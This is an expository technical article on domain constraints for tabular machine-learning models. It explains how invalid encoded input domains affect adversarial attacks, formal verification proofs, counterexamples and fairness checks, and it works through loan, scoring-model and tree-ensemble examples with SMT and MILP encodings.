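# Domain constraints on valid inputs for tabular and structured data models

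## What makes an input valid for a tabular model

Tabular data consist of records, such as loan applications, hospital admissions or summaries of network traffic, that share a fixed list of named fields. Models trained on such data score borrowers, predict which patients will survive intensive care and identify phishing pages. The fields obey rules, usually called domain constraints. For example, an amount borrowed must be positive, and a patient's lowest haemoglobin reading cannot exceed the highest. Real records already satisfy these rules, so people who only run a model on real records can mostly ignore them. The rules matter when testers give the model invented records, which formal verification and adversarial attacks both depend on.

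The loan application below is made up, but lenders store fields much like these.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Amount (L) | 10,000 |
| Monthly interest (R) | 1% |
| Term (T), either 36 or 60 months | 36 months |
| Monthly instalment (I) | 332.14 |
| Open accounts | 6 |
| Total accounts, open and closed | 14 |
| Age | 41 |

The amount, the rate and the term fix the instalment. Each month the debt grows by the interest rate and shrinks by one payment, and after T months it has to reach zero. Solving that condition for the payment gives

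I = L·R(1+R)^T / ((1+R)^T − 1)

A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of 10,000 × 0.01 × 1.01^36 / (1.01^36 − 1) = 332.14. Over 60 months, the instalment would be 222.44. In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) found this relation and nine other rules linking fields in public data from Lending Club, a US loan platform. If someone lowers the amount to 9,900 but leaves the instalment at 332.14, the record is invalid because the instalment at that rate and term should be 328.82.

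The valid domain is the set of records that can really occur. A verifier or an attack works with an encoded domain, which is the set of inputs its user has specified. The encoded domain may include records that can't occur, leave out records that can, or both.

### Structural, relational and mutability constraints

A structural constraint governs one field or the way a database stores it, such as its type, range or list of categories. The loan term, for example, is a category with two values, 36 and 60 months. Many models cannot take category names as input, so engineers use a one-hot encoding, which has one entry per category and sets exactly one entry to 1 and the rest to 0. Here (1, 0) means 36 months and (0, 1) means 60. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, list three ways an altered record can break such a field. An entry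 may take a value other than 0 or 1, as in (0.7, 0.3), several entries may be 1, as in (1, 1), or none may be, as in (0, 0). A legitimate switch of category changes exactly two entries. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that if an engineer dropped one category's column before training, the check for all-zero entries rejects genuine records of that category, because their remaining entries are all 0.

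The age in a patient record must be between zero and the longest human lifespan, the bounds given in *Counterfactual Training* (2026). In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) describe a phishing detector with a yes/no field for whether a web page uses the "mailto" function. If an attack sets that field to 0.5, the input is invalid because no web page could produce that value.

Someone has to choose the limits of each feature's valid range. Simonetto and colleagues used the smallest and largest values in the Lending Club training data, which excludes an applicant who borrows slightly more than anyone in that data. *Counterfactual Training* uses looser limits. Its lower limit is the observed minimum or the mean minus three standard deviations, whichever is smaller. For ages with a mean of 39 and a standard deviation of 14, that limit is −3, which is below the zero in the paper's own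 example.

A relational constraint, such as the instalment formula, links several fields. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) uses the credit example that open accounts cannot outnumber total accounts. In clinical data, *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (2024) requires the maximum recorded haemoglobin to be at least the minimum, and *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025) applies the same idea to blood pressure. Ben-Tov and colleagues give the phishing example of an altered page on which 100% of the links are empty and 20% lead to other sites. Each percentage is possible on its own, but no page can have both, so checking one field at a time would miss the error.

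Datasets differ greatly in how many such rules they have. Of the five datasets in *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), the intensive-care data have 31 rules and the botnet traffic data have 360. The malware data have only seven, but most of their 24,222 fields appear in every rule.

A mutability constraint specifies which fields may differ between an original record and an altered one, and in which direction. The loan applicant cannot change their age. In the Lending Club data, the 2021 study also froze the 19 features that the lender controls. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) looks for recourse, a change a person could really make that would turn a refusal into an approval. In diabetes records, it holds age and number of pregnancies fixed. Botnet traffic has a one-way rule, according to Simonetto and colleagues, because an attacker cannot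 reduce the number of connections. *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial risk models, specifies that when an immutable field is a category, all its one-hot entries must stay frozen together.

Mutability rules involve more judgement than the other kinds. Papers set different rules for COMPAS, a dataset of US defendants used to predict reoffending. *DASH* (2026), a method for finding minimal changes that flip a model's answer, lets age and the count of prior offences rise but never fall, and holds no feature fixed. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* holds sex fixed and sets no rule about the direction of other changes. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, treat both sex and race as immutable. These differences may come partly from the papers' purposes. A person who takes two years to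 follow advice will be older by the end, but tampering with a file takes too little time for age to change.

Mutability rules also differ logically from structural and relational rules, because checking one requires two records. Structural and relational rules can each be checked on a single record, so together they define a set of valid records. The loan application with age 31 in place of 41 is in that set, but it belongs to a different applicant, and the original applicant cannot change into that one. The admissible alterations of a record are therefore the valid records that differ from it only in permitted ways, and they depend on the starting record. Some fairness tests deliberately reverse the mutability rule by comparing two applicants who differ only in age, the one field that recourse must leave unchanged.

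### Why small changes suit images better than records

All pixels in an image share one range, commonly 0 to 255. If an attack adds faint noise and then clips any value outside that range, the result is still an image. Even if no camera would take it, it can be displayed and a model can classify it. Simonetto and colleagues point out that the only constraints in the usual image setting are this range and the limit on the size of the change. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) likewise treats clipping as sufficient for images but not for tables, which mix continuous, whole-number and categorical fields on different scales.

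Much of the contrast comes from the shape of the set of valid inputs. The pixel ranges define a solid box, so a small change to a point inside it usually gives another valid point. An equality such as the instalment formula confines valid records to a thin surface, so almost every small change makes a record invalid. For example, reducing the amount by 1% without changing the other fields violates the formula.

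He et al. compare the effects of the same attack on image and tabular data. A one-step method misled an image classifier about a sleeping koala without visibly changing the picture, but its changes to a diabetes record were obvious. In another case, an attack called LowProFool changed a person's age from 23 to 41.69, body mass index from 29.70 to 67.10, and insulin reading from 45 to 2.65. He et al. call the new index unrealistic and the new insulin reading infeasible. Both judgments are debatable, because a few people do have an index that high, and the insulin range they cite (16 to 166) is a reference range, which real patients can fall outside. Adding more than eighteen years to the person's age is harder to defend as a valid change.

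An attack on COMPAS data changed a defendant's age from 80 to 18 but left the age category at "Greater than 45". The two values contradict each other, which is clear without medical judgement, but range checks would pass both because each is possible on its own.

Attacks can also break one-hot fields, in which exactly one entry should be 1 and the rest 0. Silva and colleagues ran HopSkipJumpAttack, a method designed for images, on 1,000 network records without any constraints. It raised entries in the connection-state field to as high as 247,739. Clipping the entries to the range 0 to 1 would have fixed their size but could still have left several states active at once.

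### Feature space and problem space

The loan model takes a list of numbers as input, not the applicant or contract itself. The set of all such lists is the feature space. The problem space holds the real objects from which software computes the numbers, such as loan files, web pages, and network traffic. Simonetto and colleagues write this computation as a mapping φ from an object z to a feature vector x. They observe that any vector computed from a real object satisfies all the domain constraints by construction.

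A vector can satisfy every rule an analyst has written down and still correspond to no real object, because the analyst may have missed a rule. Even when a vector does correspond to an object, an attacker may be unable to produce it. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy describe how, in credit scoring, the applicant influences some features and internal processing later adds others, which the applicant may not know about. For the loan above, the applicant requests an amount and a term, and the lender sets the rate and calculates the instalment. An attack that changes only the instalment, lowering it to 300, therefore alters a number that only the lender can enter. If the lender's monitoring detects the inconsistency, the system quarantines the application and returns a rejection.

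Attackers can also edit the object itself, such as a phishing page or a malicious program, which guarantees that the result is a real object. But each domain needs its own set of permitted edits, and editing and checking whole objects takes more computation than changing numbers. Researchers who want one method for many domains therefore tend to search the feature space and use constraints to stay close to feature values that real objects could have.

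### Verification queries and adversarial examples

In a verification query, a solver checks whether any input in the encoded domain violates a stated property. For the loan model, the property might be that asking for less money, with everything else equal, never turns an approval into a refusal. If the solver finds a pair of applications that violates this property, it returns the pair as a counterexample. If it establishes that no such pair exists, the property is proved for the encoded domain. The solver may also run out of time before reaching either result.

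"Everything else equal" cannot be taken literally here, because the instalment has to fall when the amount does. A query that leaves out the instalment formula might produce a pair in which the amount drops by 100 and the instalment triples. The model does fail on that pair, but the counterexample is spurious because the pair cannot occur.

An adversarial example starts from one real record. Ben-Tov and colleagues define the task as finding a change δ to a record x with correct label y such that the model no longer predicts y for x + δ, the altered record satisfies the constraints, and the change stays within a set limit. The limit may apply to the number of altered fields, the size of the alterations, or a combination of the two. A failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists, because an attack tries only some of the permitted changes, while a completed verification run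 covers all of them.

### A grammar for the rules

Both methods need the rules in machine-readable form. Simonetto and colleagues surveyed the constraints in earlier work and designed a small grammar to cover them. In simplified form, it has two layers.

- An expression is a constant, a field, the original value of a field, or two expressions joined by +, −, × or /.
- A rule compares two expressions (with <, ≤, =, ≠, ≥ or >), or requires a field to equal one of a list of expressions, or joins two rules with "and" (∧) or "or" (∨).

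The loan rules then look like this, where T36 and T60 are the two one-hot entries, q36 = (1+R)^36, q60 = (1+R)^60, and age⁰ is the age in the original application.

| Rule | Kind | In the grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Amount and rate are positive | Structural | L > 0 ∧ R > 0 |
| Exactly one term is active | Structural | T36 ∈ {0, 1} ∧ T60 ∈ {0, 1} ∧ T36 + T60 = 1 |
| Open accounts do not outnumber total accounts | Relational | open ≤ total |
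| Instalment matches the loan | Relational | (T36 = 1 ∧ I = L·R·q36/(q36 − 1)) ∨ (T60 = 1 ∧ I = L·R·q60/(q60 − 1)) |
| Age stays the same | Mutability | age = age⁰ |

The last row is possible only because an expression may refer to the original record. Such references can also express one-way rules. For example, connections ≥ connections⁰ means that an attacker cannot remove traffic.

The instalment row is longer than the formula because the grammar has no powers. A fixed exponent, as in (1+R)^36, can be written as repeated multiplication, but an exponent that is itself a field cannot be written. Since there are only two possible loan terms, the constraint can cover each case separately and join them with "or". The grammar also lacks "if … then", which "or" can replace. For example, the phishing data contain the rule that an address with at least one "http" must have at least one slash, which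 becomes (http ≤ 0) ∨ (slashes > 0). The grammar can require a whole number only by listing the allowed values up to some limit, as in open ∈ {0, 1, 2, …}. In the 2023 paper, Simonetto and colleagues make field types a separate kind of constraint alongside the grammar.

Later work expresses much the same constraints in other notations. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025), for instance, covers bounds, linear links and non-linear links with one general definition. The grammar's practical advantage is that a program can translate each rule into a numerical penalty that grows as a record violates the rule more severely. An attacker can then try to reduce that penalty. Analysts can write the rules by hand, as in the table, or use software to mine them from data.

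In the table, the instalment formula gives 332.1431, but the lender stores 332.14. A solver that enforced strict equality would therefore exclude the genuine application from the encoded domain. The instalment rule needs a tolerance of half a cent on either side, which the grammar can express as two inequalities.

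## What a proof or a counterexample shows when the encoded domain is wrong

A solver searches only the encoded domain, so its user has to work out what the result means for records that can really occur. Call the valid domain V and the encoded domain D. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) gives the standard form of a query, which in this notation reads:

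for every input x, if x is in D, then the model's output on x has the stated property

The solver returns "satisfiable" if some input in D breaks the property and "unsatisfiable" if none does, so an "unsatisfiable" result proves the property. V does not appear in the query.

### Domains that are too wide, too narrow, or both

A single unsafe input refutes a property of the form "every input in D is safe", so adding inputs to D can only make the property harder to prove, and removing inputs can only make it easier.

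| Relation of D to V | A proof over D | A counterexample in D |
|---|---|---|
| D equals V | Covers every valid record | Is a valid record |
| D contains V and more | Covers every valid record | May be spurious |
| D lies inside V | Leaves some valid records uncovered | Is a valid record |
| Neither contains the other | Leaves some valid records uncovered | May be spurious |

In the last row, neither verdict automatically carries over to V. The proof still holds for valid records inside D, and an analyst can check whether a particular counterexample obeys the rules. For properties that assert that some suitable input exists, such as recourse, the two verdicts swap roles.

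The case in the last row is probably the most common in practice. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022), a tool that checks neural networks for fairness, limits each field to the range found in the training data, such as 1 to 100 working hours a week. Such limits can exclude valid records, as the Lending Club ranges did. On loan data, they would also admit impossible records if no rules linked the fields, such as an applicant with 20 open accounts but only 14 accounts in total.

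Software verification has documented cases of proofs that cover too few inputs and of spurious counterexamples. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes a system that infers what inputs a Python program accepts and then tries to prove the program correct. The evaluation used "mutants", programs that someone had deliberately altered, and the system verified five that the benchmark labelled faulty. In three of the five, the inferred domain was too narrow. One of these mutants failed on empty strings and on strings with stray spaces, and the inferred condition excluded both. The other two failed on decimal numbers, but the translation accepted only whole numbers. The three proofs were correct, but they covered fewer inputs than the programs accept. In another of the five cases, the benchmark was wrong. It had labelled the mutant faulty because of a test with a negative number, which the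 program's specification rules out, so the test was a spurious counterexample.

### A spurious counterexample, worked through

Suppose a lender wants to confirm that a model refuses every application in a high-risk segment. Within the segment, only the purpose of the loan varies. It has three categories, car, holiday and home repairs, and the one-hot entries z1, z2 and z3 represent them. The model approves when this score is positive:

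score = 2z1 − z2 + 0.5z3 − 2.2

If the query lets each entry be 0 or 1 but omits the rule that exactly one is 1, there are eight inputs.

| (z1, z2, z3) | Valid? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | Yes | −0.2 |
| (0, 1, 0) | Yes | −3.2 |
| (0, 0, 1) | Yes | −1.7 |
| (0, 0, 0) | No | −2.2 |
| (1, 1, 0) | No | −1.2 |
| (1, 0, 1) | No | 0.3 |
| (0, 1, 1) | No | −2.7 |
| (1, 1, 1) | No | −0.7 |

The solver returns (1, 0, 1), which encodes a loan for both a car and home repairs, although each loan has only one purpose. The model would approve this input, but no application can produce it. The model rejects all three valid categories, so the property holds on V and the counterexample is spurious.

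The false alarm arises because the input gets both the 2 points for a car and the 0.5 for home repairs. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances*, warn of the same effect in models that add up the outputs of many decision trees. A solver can combine paths through different trees that no real record would follow together, and so reach very large outputs. They recommend giving the solver the exactly-one rule and other background knowledge.

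Adding z1 + z2 + z3 = 1 to the query removes the counterexample. The rule that entries are whole numbers isn't needed here because the model's score is linear. The score of any mixture of categories is the same mixture of the three valid scores, so it cannot exceed −0.2. For example, (0.7, 0.3, 0) scores −1.1. Without the whole-number rule, D is still wider than V, but the proof over D also holds for V. This argument about mixtures doesn't extend to neural networks, which might refuse two categories but approve a mixture of them.

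The spurious input is easy to recognise here because the rule is known. Valid images are harder to define. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) discusses what would be a reasonable input to a digit recogniser, but in practice uses inputs close to the test images. *VeriFlow* (2024) instead restricts the search with a model of the data distribution. The counterexamples were noise without that model and odd but recognisable digits with it. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) similarly describes counterexamples from outside the data distribution as "of little value".

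That judgement is too harsh for tabular data if it covers records that are merely rare. A 97-year-old's application for a first loan is very unusual but valid, and the lender has to decide it. Restricting D to typical records would leave such applicants out of the proof.

### Fairness and other properties of pairs

Biswas and Rajan call a model individually fair if it always gives the same answer to two records that differ only in protected attributes, such as race or sex. The query now covers pairs of records, so the containment argument compares the pairs the query admits with the pairs that can occur. A counterexample is genuine only if both its records are valid.

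Verifiers usually apply their domain rules to both records. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) requires correct category encodings in each. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025) requires both records to lie in D, but its D contains every combination of field values, with no rules between fields. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) also defines fairness over every combination of sensitive and non-sensitive values. If age is the protected attribute, such a domain lets a verifier compare a 70-year-old who has worked for 45 years with a 20-year-old who has worked just as long. Treating the two differently does not show that a model is unfair to anyone who could exist. Huang and colleagues do limit their guarantee to "within the encoded domain".

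Biswas and Rajan also define a relaxed version of fairness, in which the other fields may differ slightly, for example by five years of age. It covers more pairs, so a proof of the relaxed version implies the basic property, but not the reverse. Their "targeted" version covers only a chosen group, such as sales staff with at least a high-school education who work more than 50 hours a week. If that group consists of valid records, a counterexample within it is also a counterexample for the whole population, while a proof covers only the group.

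### Why neither direction is safe for rates

Some fairness properties concern approval rates instead of individual records. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) defines demographic parity as a requirement that a disadvantaged group's approval rate be at least a set fraction, commonly 0.8, of an advantaged group's rate. Rates depend on how likely each record is, so the query needs a probability distribution as well as a domain. The containment argument fails for these properties because extra records can move a rate up or down.

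Suppose the model approves 60% of valid applications from group A and 40% from group B. The ratio of the two rates is 0.67, so the model fails the test. Now suppose the distribution in the query puts half of each group's probability on impossible records, and the model approves all of them.

| Records counted | Group A | Group B | Ratio | Result at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid only | 60% | 40% | 0.67 | Fails |
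| Half valid, half impossible | 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 100% = 80% | 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 100% = 70% | 0.875 | Passes |

Here D contains V, but a proof over D is still wrong about V. Impossible records can also make a fair model fail. If half of each group's records in D are impossible, a model that approves 60% of valid applications in both groups, all of group A's impossible records and none of group B's has approval rates of 80% and 30% over D. A domain that omits valid records can make a model look fairer than it is. If group A's rate is 60% and group B's is 40%, omitting a quarter of group B's applications, all of them refused, raises its rate to 53% and the ratio of the two rates from 0.67 to 0.89. Boetius and colleagues found that some benchmark networks that had passed were unfair once the inputs excluded unrealistic values such as negative ages.

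Impossible records can be removed from an approval rate by dividing the probability that a record is both approved and valid by the probability that it is valid. In the example, this gives 30%/50% = 60% for group A and 20%/50% = 40% for group B, which restores the ratio of 0.67. Boetius and colleagues use the same division for domains defined by linear rules. The probabilities of the valid records still have to be realistic. They say that for real fairness checks, domain experts should construct the distribution carefully and not fit it to the model's training data.

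Failure counts depend on the domain in the same way. In *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025) estimate the share of inputs that are counterexamples instead of returning a single counterexample. For the loan-purpose model, that share is one in eight over all the 0/1 combinations and zero over the valid ones. Test coverage, which measures how much of a model's behaviour the tests exercise, also depends on the domain. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola and Dwyer (2021) found that three test generators produced many invalid inputs and that these can falsely inflate coverage.

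### Contradictory rules make everything provable

If the domain constraints contradict each other, the encoded domain D is empty. No input in D can then violate any property, so a verifier reports a proof whatever the model does. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) states the general principle that, in classical logic, every conclusion follows from inconsistent assumptions.

An encoded domain can easily end up empty by accident. Suppose one analyst writes a monthly interest rate of 1% as 0.01 and requires R to be at most 0.05. A colleague, whose file stores the same rate as 1, requires R to be at least 0.5. Each rule can be satisfied alone, but no loan satisfies both, so the verifier will confirm both that the model approves every application and that it refuses every application.

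Certora's *Vacuity*, a help page for a program verifier, gives a smaller example, in which a rule requires both x > y and y > x and then asserts something false. By default the tool marks the rule as verified, and users must turn on an extra check to catch the contradiction. Dafny (2023), a programming language with a built-in verifier, has an optional warning for contradictory assumptions.

The basic remedy is to ask the solver whether any input satisfies the rules, leaving out the model and the property. *Sequent-Prover* (2026), which trains a language model to use a solver, includes a puzzle where the problem showed up because a statement and its negation both came back unsatisfiable. The trained model then queried the premises alone, and they were unsatisfiable too. *Approaches for Software Verification of an Emergency Recovery System* (2015), a study of software for small drones, follows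 each assumption with an assertion that must fail if the program reaches it. If the assertion doesn't fail, the assumptions so far have excluded every run of the program, which also helps to locate the faulty assumption.

*Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* uses unsatisfiable cores to find contradictions. A core is a subset of a query's conditions that cannot all be true at once. If the core contains only domain rules, the proof gives no information about the model.

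The check should include every condition that limits when the property applies. Kresse and colleagues tested a kind of fairness that applies only when the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. A high enough threshold would make any model pass, because no input would reach it. So they confirmed that at least one input reached each threshold they found.

A query about pairs can be empty even if every rule is correct. Suppose the query about asking for a smaller loan requires the two applications to match on everything except the amount. The instalment formula then forces the amounts to match too, so no pair satisfies the query and every model passes. Adding the half-cent tolerance for rounding allows pairs whose amounts differ by up to about 30 cents for the 36-month loan at 1%. The query then passes the check for emptiness, but the proof still does not cover someone who asks for 100 less.

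### How wide should the domain be?

A proof over a wide domain covers every input inside it, which is a reason to leave some rules out on purpose. The proof still holds if an analyst later finds that an omitted relational rule was wrong. It also covers records that nobody expected, including those caused by faults in the software that prepares the data, as long as they fall inside the wide limits. For example, if a program sets a new loan purpose without clearing the old one, the model receives (1, 0, 1) and scores it, although no such loan exists.

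Wide limits may also take less expertise to set. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024) gives the example of a neural network that controls internet traffic, where translating congestion levels into input bounds requires knowledge of routing.

The property may be false on the wide domain, in which case no proof exists. The loan-purpose model refuses every valid application in its segment, but no verifier can prove this over all eight combinations because it is false for some invalid ones. The lender gets a counterexample that cannot occur and still doesn't know whether the model is safe on valid records. Lowering every score by 0.4 would make the property true of all eight combinations, but if the lender uses the same score elsewhere, the change would also turn away genuine applicants who had only just qualified.

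A sensible compromise is to start with a wide domain and add a rule only when a counterexample violates it. The loan-purpose model needs one added rule, z1 + z2 + z3 = 1. Analysts can also start with many rules and find out which ones the proof used. *Using Proof Dependencies to Manage Verification Projects* (2026) treats this as part of auditing a proof, along with identifying assumptions that the proof does not need. Analysts can then remove any unused rule, and the proof holds over a wider domain. For assumptions about code that a project will not verify, the paper recommends reviewing them and, where possible, testing them while the program runs.

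### Rejecting invalid records before the model sees them

*AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* distinguishes assumptions that can hold together from assumptions that do hold in the deployed system. A lender can make many domain rules hold in deployment by rejecting any record that breaks one. If the lender enforces every rule that defines D this way, the model scores only records in D, so a proof over D covers every score it gives, even if D is a poor description of V.

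The check must apply the same rules as the proof, with the same tolerances. If the proof assumes an instalment is correct to half a cent and the check allows errors of a whole cent, the model will score some records that the proof does not cover. The check should also examine the numbers the model reads, because an encoding error can turn a valid application form into an invalid input such as (1, 0, 1). *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) uses the term "embedding gap" for the wider difficulty of connecting a proof about a network's input numbers to the objects those numbers represent.

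A system can correct an invalid record instead of rejecting it. To enforce a rule that years of education cannot exceed age, Boetius and colleagues added a layer in front of the network that replaces the education value with the smaller of the two numbers. They did this to reproduce a benchmark's rule, but a deployed system could include the same layer, and the proof would then cover the layer and the network together. The corrected record may still be untrue. For example, if a 20-year-old is listed with 25 years of education, the layer changes the 25 to 20.

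If D is too narrow, rejecting inputs outside it turns away genuine applicants. The proof is still correct for everyone the model scores, but it doesn't cover the applicants who were turned away. If D excludes more valid applications from group B than from group A, the approval rates might pass the 0.8 test among scored applications but fail it among all applicants. Enforcing D also doesn't make the assumed probabilities within it correct.

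To enforce mutability rules, the system must also keep the original record. Individual fairness is easier in this respect because a proof over all pairs in D already covers any two applications that pass the check. It also covers a real applicant's hypothetical twin if that twin is in D.

Conditions learned from the model itself are a different kind of safeguard. In *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment*, Ahmed and Gao (2024) start from a condition on a network's output and work backwards through its layers to a condition on the input, which they use to judge whether a prediction on new data is trustworthy. Across 29 models, the method had a recall of 0.98 and an F1 score, which combines recall with precision, of 0.84. It can flag doubtful predictions, but it makes errors, so it cannot guarantee that the predictions it accepts are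 correct. Its conditions also do not describe which records can occur.

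## How constraints are written into solver queries

A verification query searches for a counterexample, so it joins three parts with "and": a formula for the model, the rules that define the encoded domain, and the negation of the property. Any input that satisfies all three lies in the domain and violates the property. The rules take a different form in each solver family. SMT solvers, which combine logic with arithmetic, suit tree ensembles. MILP solvers, which handle linear formulas with some whole-number variables, suit neural networks. SAT solvers, whose variables are only true or false, suit networks built from logic gates.

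### Tree ensembles as SMT formulas

A decision tree sends each record left or right at a series of splits until the record reaches a leaf, which holds a number. Devos and colleagues encode an ensemble of these trees by giving tree m an output variable Wm and defining the ensemble's output F as the sum of these variables. They translate each tree from the top down. A split becomes "(condition ∧ left branch) ∨ (¬condition ∧ right branch)", where ¬ means "not", and a leaf with value v becomes Wm = v. They combine this formula with the user's question and with "background knowledge", which covers facts about the subject and consequences of how engineers built the fields. In text data, for example, if the field for a two-word phrase is true, the fields for both words must be true.

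A made-up model with two trees approves a loan when F > 0. The lender uses it only for a high-risk segment and expects it to reject every application there. The query looks like this.

| Part | Formula |
|---|---|
| Tree 1 | (open < 10 ∧ W1 = −0.4) ∨ (open ≥ 10 ∧ W1 = 0.4) |
| Tree 2 | (total < 8 ∧ [(open < 12 ∧ W2 = 0.3) ∨ (open ≥ 12 ∧ W2 = 0.9)]) ∨ (total ≥ 8 ∧ W2 = −0.5) |
| Sum | F = W1 + W2 |
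| Question | F > 0 |
| Background knowledge | open ≤ total |

The trees have two and three leaves, which makes six combinations.

| Tree 1 leaf | Tree 2 leaf | F | Can a valid record reach both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| open < 10 | total < 8, open < 12 | −0.1 | Yes |
| open < 10 | total < 8, open ≥ 12 | 0.5 | No, the splits contradict each other |
| open < 10 | total ≥ 8 | −0.9 | Yes |
| open ≥ 10 | total < 8, open < 12 | 0.7 | No, open exceeds total |
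| open ≥ 10 | total < 8, open ≥ 12 | 1.3 | No, open exceeds total |
| open ≥ 10 | total ≥ 8 | −0.1 | Yes |

The background knowledge rules out inputs such as an applicant with 12 open accounts and 7 accounts in total, which the solver could otherwise return. Only the three combinations with negative scores remain, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which proves the property. A verifier can discard contradictory splits without any domain rules, as the tool VoTE does in Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019).

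Devos and colleagues also prune the trees before running the solver. They delete a branch if the conditions on the path to it can't hold together with the question and the background knowledge. In the example, this removes the 0.9 leaf, because someone with fewer than 8 accounts in total can't have 12 open ones. It doesn't remove the combination that scores 0.7, because each of its leaves can be reached by some valid record. No valid record reaches both, so the solver still has to exclude the pair.

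The constraints in a query can also be used to prune branches. If a query covers only men aged 32 or older, no record can follow the left branch of a split on "age < 23". In a digit-recognition test that limited how far each pixel could change, pruning removed about 80% of roughly 5,000 leaves. If the solver still runs out of time, the method splits the domain in two at the threshold that makes the most leaves unreachable, and tries each half separately. An analyst can inspect the parts that remain unsolved, and may recognise that some contain only impossible records and add a rule to exclude them. Devos and colleagues suggest this for football data, where they found it difficult to list every constraint in advance, such as the rule that players don't take penalties with their hands.

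Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, call it inefficient to collect solutions first and discard the invalid ones afterwards, because constraints often exclude large parts of the search space. Their algorithm, Veritas, picks one leaf from each tree in turn and drops a partial combination as soon as no valid record can reach all its leaves. For a limit on one field, such as age > 60, it can delete the impossible leaves before the search begins. For a rule that relates two fields, such as open ≤ total, it has to check the combination, and it drops the combination if the lowest number of open accounts that the leaves allow exceeds the highest total.

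Trees can also be encoded in other ways. In *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, Zhao and colleagues list each path from root to leaf as a set of ranges that implies the leaf's value. In *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, a study of ground movement in earthquakes, Kumar (2026) writes each tree as nested "if … then … else" expressions. A model with 100 trees becomes one expression with 2,380 leaves. The background knowledge looks the same in all these encodings because it refers only to the input fields.

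### Neural networks as mixed-integer programs

In a ReLU network, each neuron computes a weighted sum a of its inputs and outputs y = max(0, a). A MILP solver accepts only linear equations and inequalities, so the encoding needs an extra variable d that is either 0 or 1. If a always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, four inequalities reproduce the neuron:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ a, y ≤ u·d, y ≤ a − l·(1 − d)

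Setting d = 1 forces y = a, and setting d = 0 forces y = 0. Domain constraints add more lines of the same kind.

| Rule | In the MILP |
|---|---|
| Exactly one loan term is active | T36 + T60 = 1, with T36 and T60 restricted to 0 or 1 |
| Accounts are counts | open and total are whole numbers from 0 to 100 |
| Open accounts do not outnumber total accounts | open − total ≤ 0 |
| An address with "http" has a slash | http ≤ 100·b, slashes ≥ b, with b restricted to 0 or 1 |
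| Age stays the same | age = 41 |

The "http" rule shows how to write "if … then" with linear inequalities. If "http" appears in the address, b must be 1, and the address must then contain at least one slash. The constant 100, called a "big M", is an upper limit on how many times "http" can appear.

MILP solvers can't handle strict inequalities. The constraint that a loan amount is positive, L > 0, can become L ≥ 0.01 without excluding any real loan, since lenders work in cents. A model's score has no such smallest unit. Replacing score > 0 with score ≥ 0 in the query is the cautious choice, because it can only add counterexamples, so a proof that none exist still holds.

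### Why entries that sum to 1 are not enough

In the scoring example with the input (1, 0, 1), the rule that the entries sum to 1 was enough because the score was linear. A single ReLU neuron can break that argument. Suppose a field has two categories and the network computes

score = min(z1, z2) − 0.2 = z1 − max(0, z1 − z2) − 0.2

| (z1, z2) | Valid? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Yes | −0.2 |
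| (0, 1) | Yes | −0.2 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | No | 0.3 |

The network's output is a refusal for both real categories but an approval for any mixture in which z1 and z2 both exceed 0.2. These mixtures make up 60% of the line between the two categories. If the query allows fractions, the solver returns one of them. Rounding it to the nearest category doesn't give a genuine counterexample, because the score drops back to −0.2. Restricting z1 and z2 to 0 or 1, which a MILP solver supports directly, rules out these false counterexamples.

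### Intervals fit boxes, not categories

MILP becomes slow for large networks because every neuron that could be on or off adds a 0/1 variable. Many faster verifiers start with a range for each input and compute a range for every neuron, layer by layer. The input ranges form a box, or hyper-rectangle. VoTE accepts only boxes as input domains, and Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) limit each input condition to constant lower and upper bounds in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*. They note that regions of a fixed size around data points work reasonably well for images, where every point in the space is a valid image, but less well for text, where the region around one sentence may contain no other valid sentence. They propose boxes with a separate range for each input as a more flexible alternative. These boxes don't help with one-hot fields, because any box that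 contains two categories also contains mixtures of them.

In the small network, if z1 and z2 each range from 0 to 1, then z1 − z2 ranges from −1 to 1, the neuron outputs 0 to 1, and the computed score ranges from −1.2 to 0.8. The upper end is correct for the box, because (1, 1) scores 0.8, but no record has both categories. The lower end is too low even for the box, where no input scores below −0.2. This happens because the calculation treats z1 and the neuron's output as independent, when the output depends on z1. For a single category such as (1, 0), every range shrinks to a point and the result is exactly −0.2.

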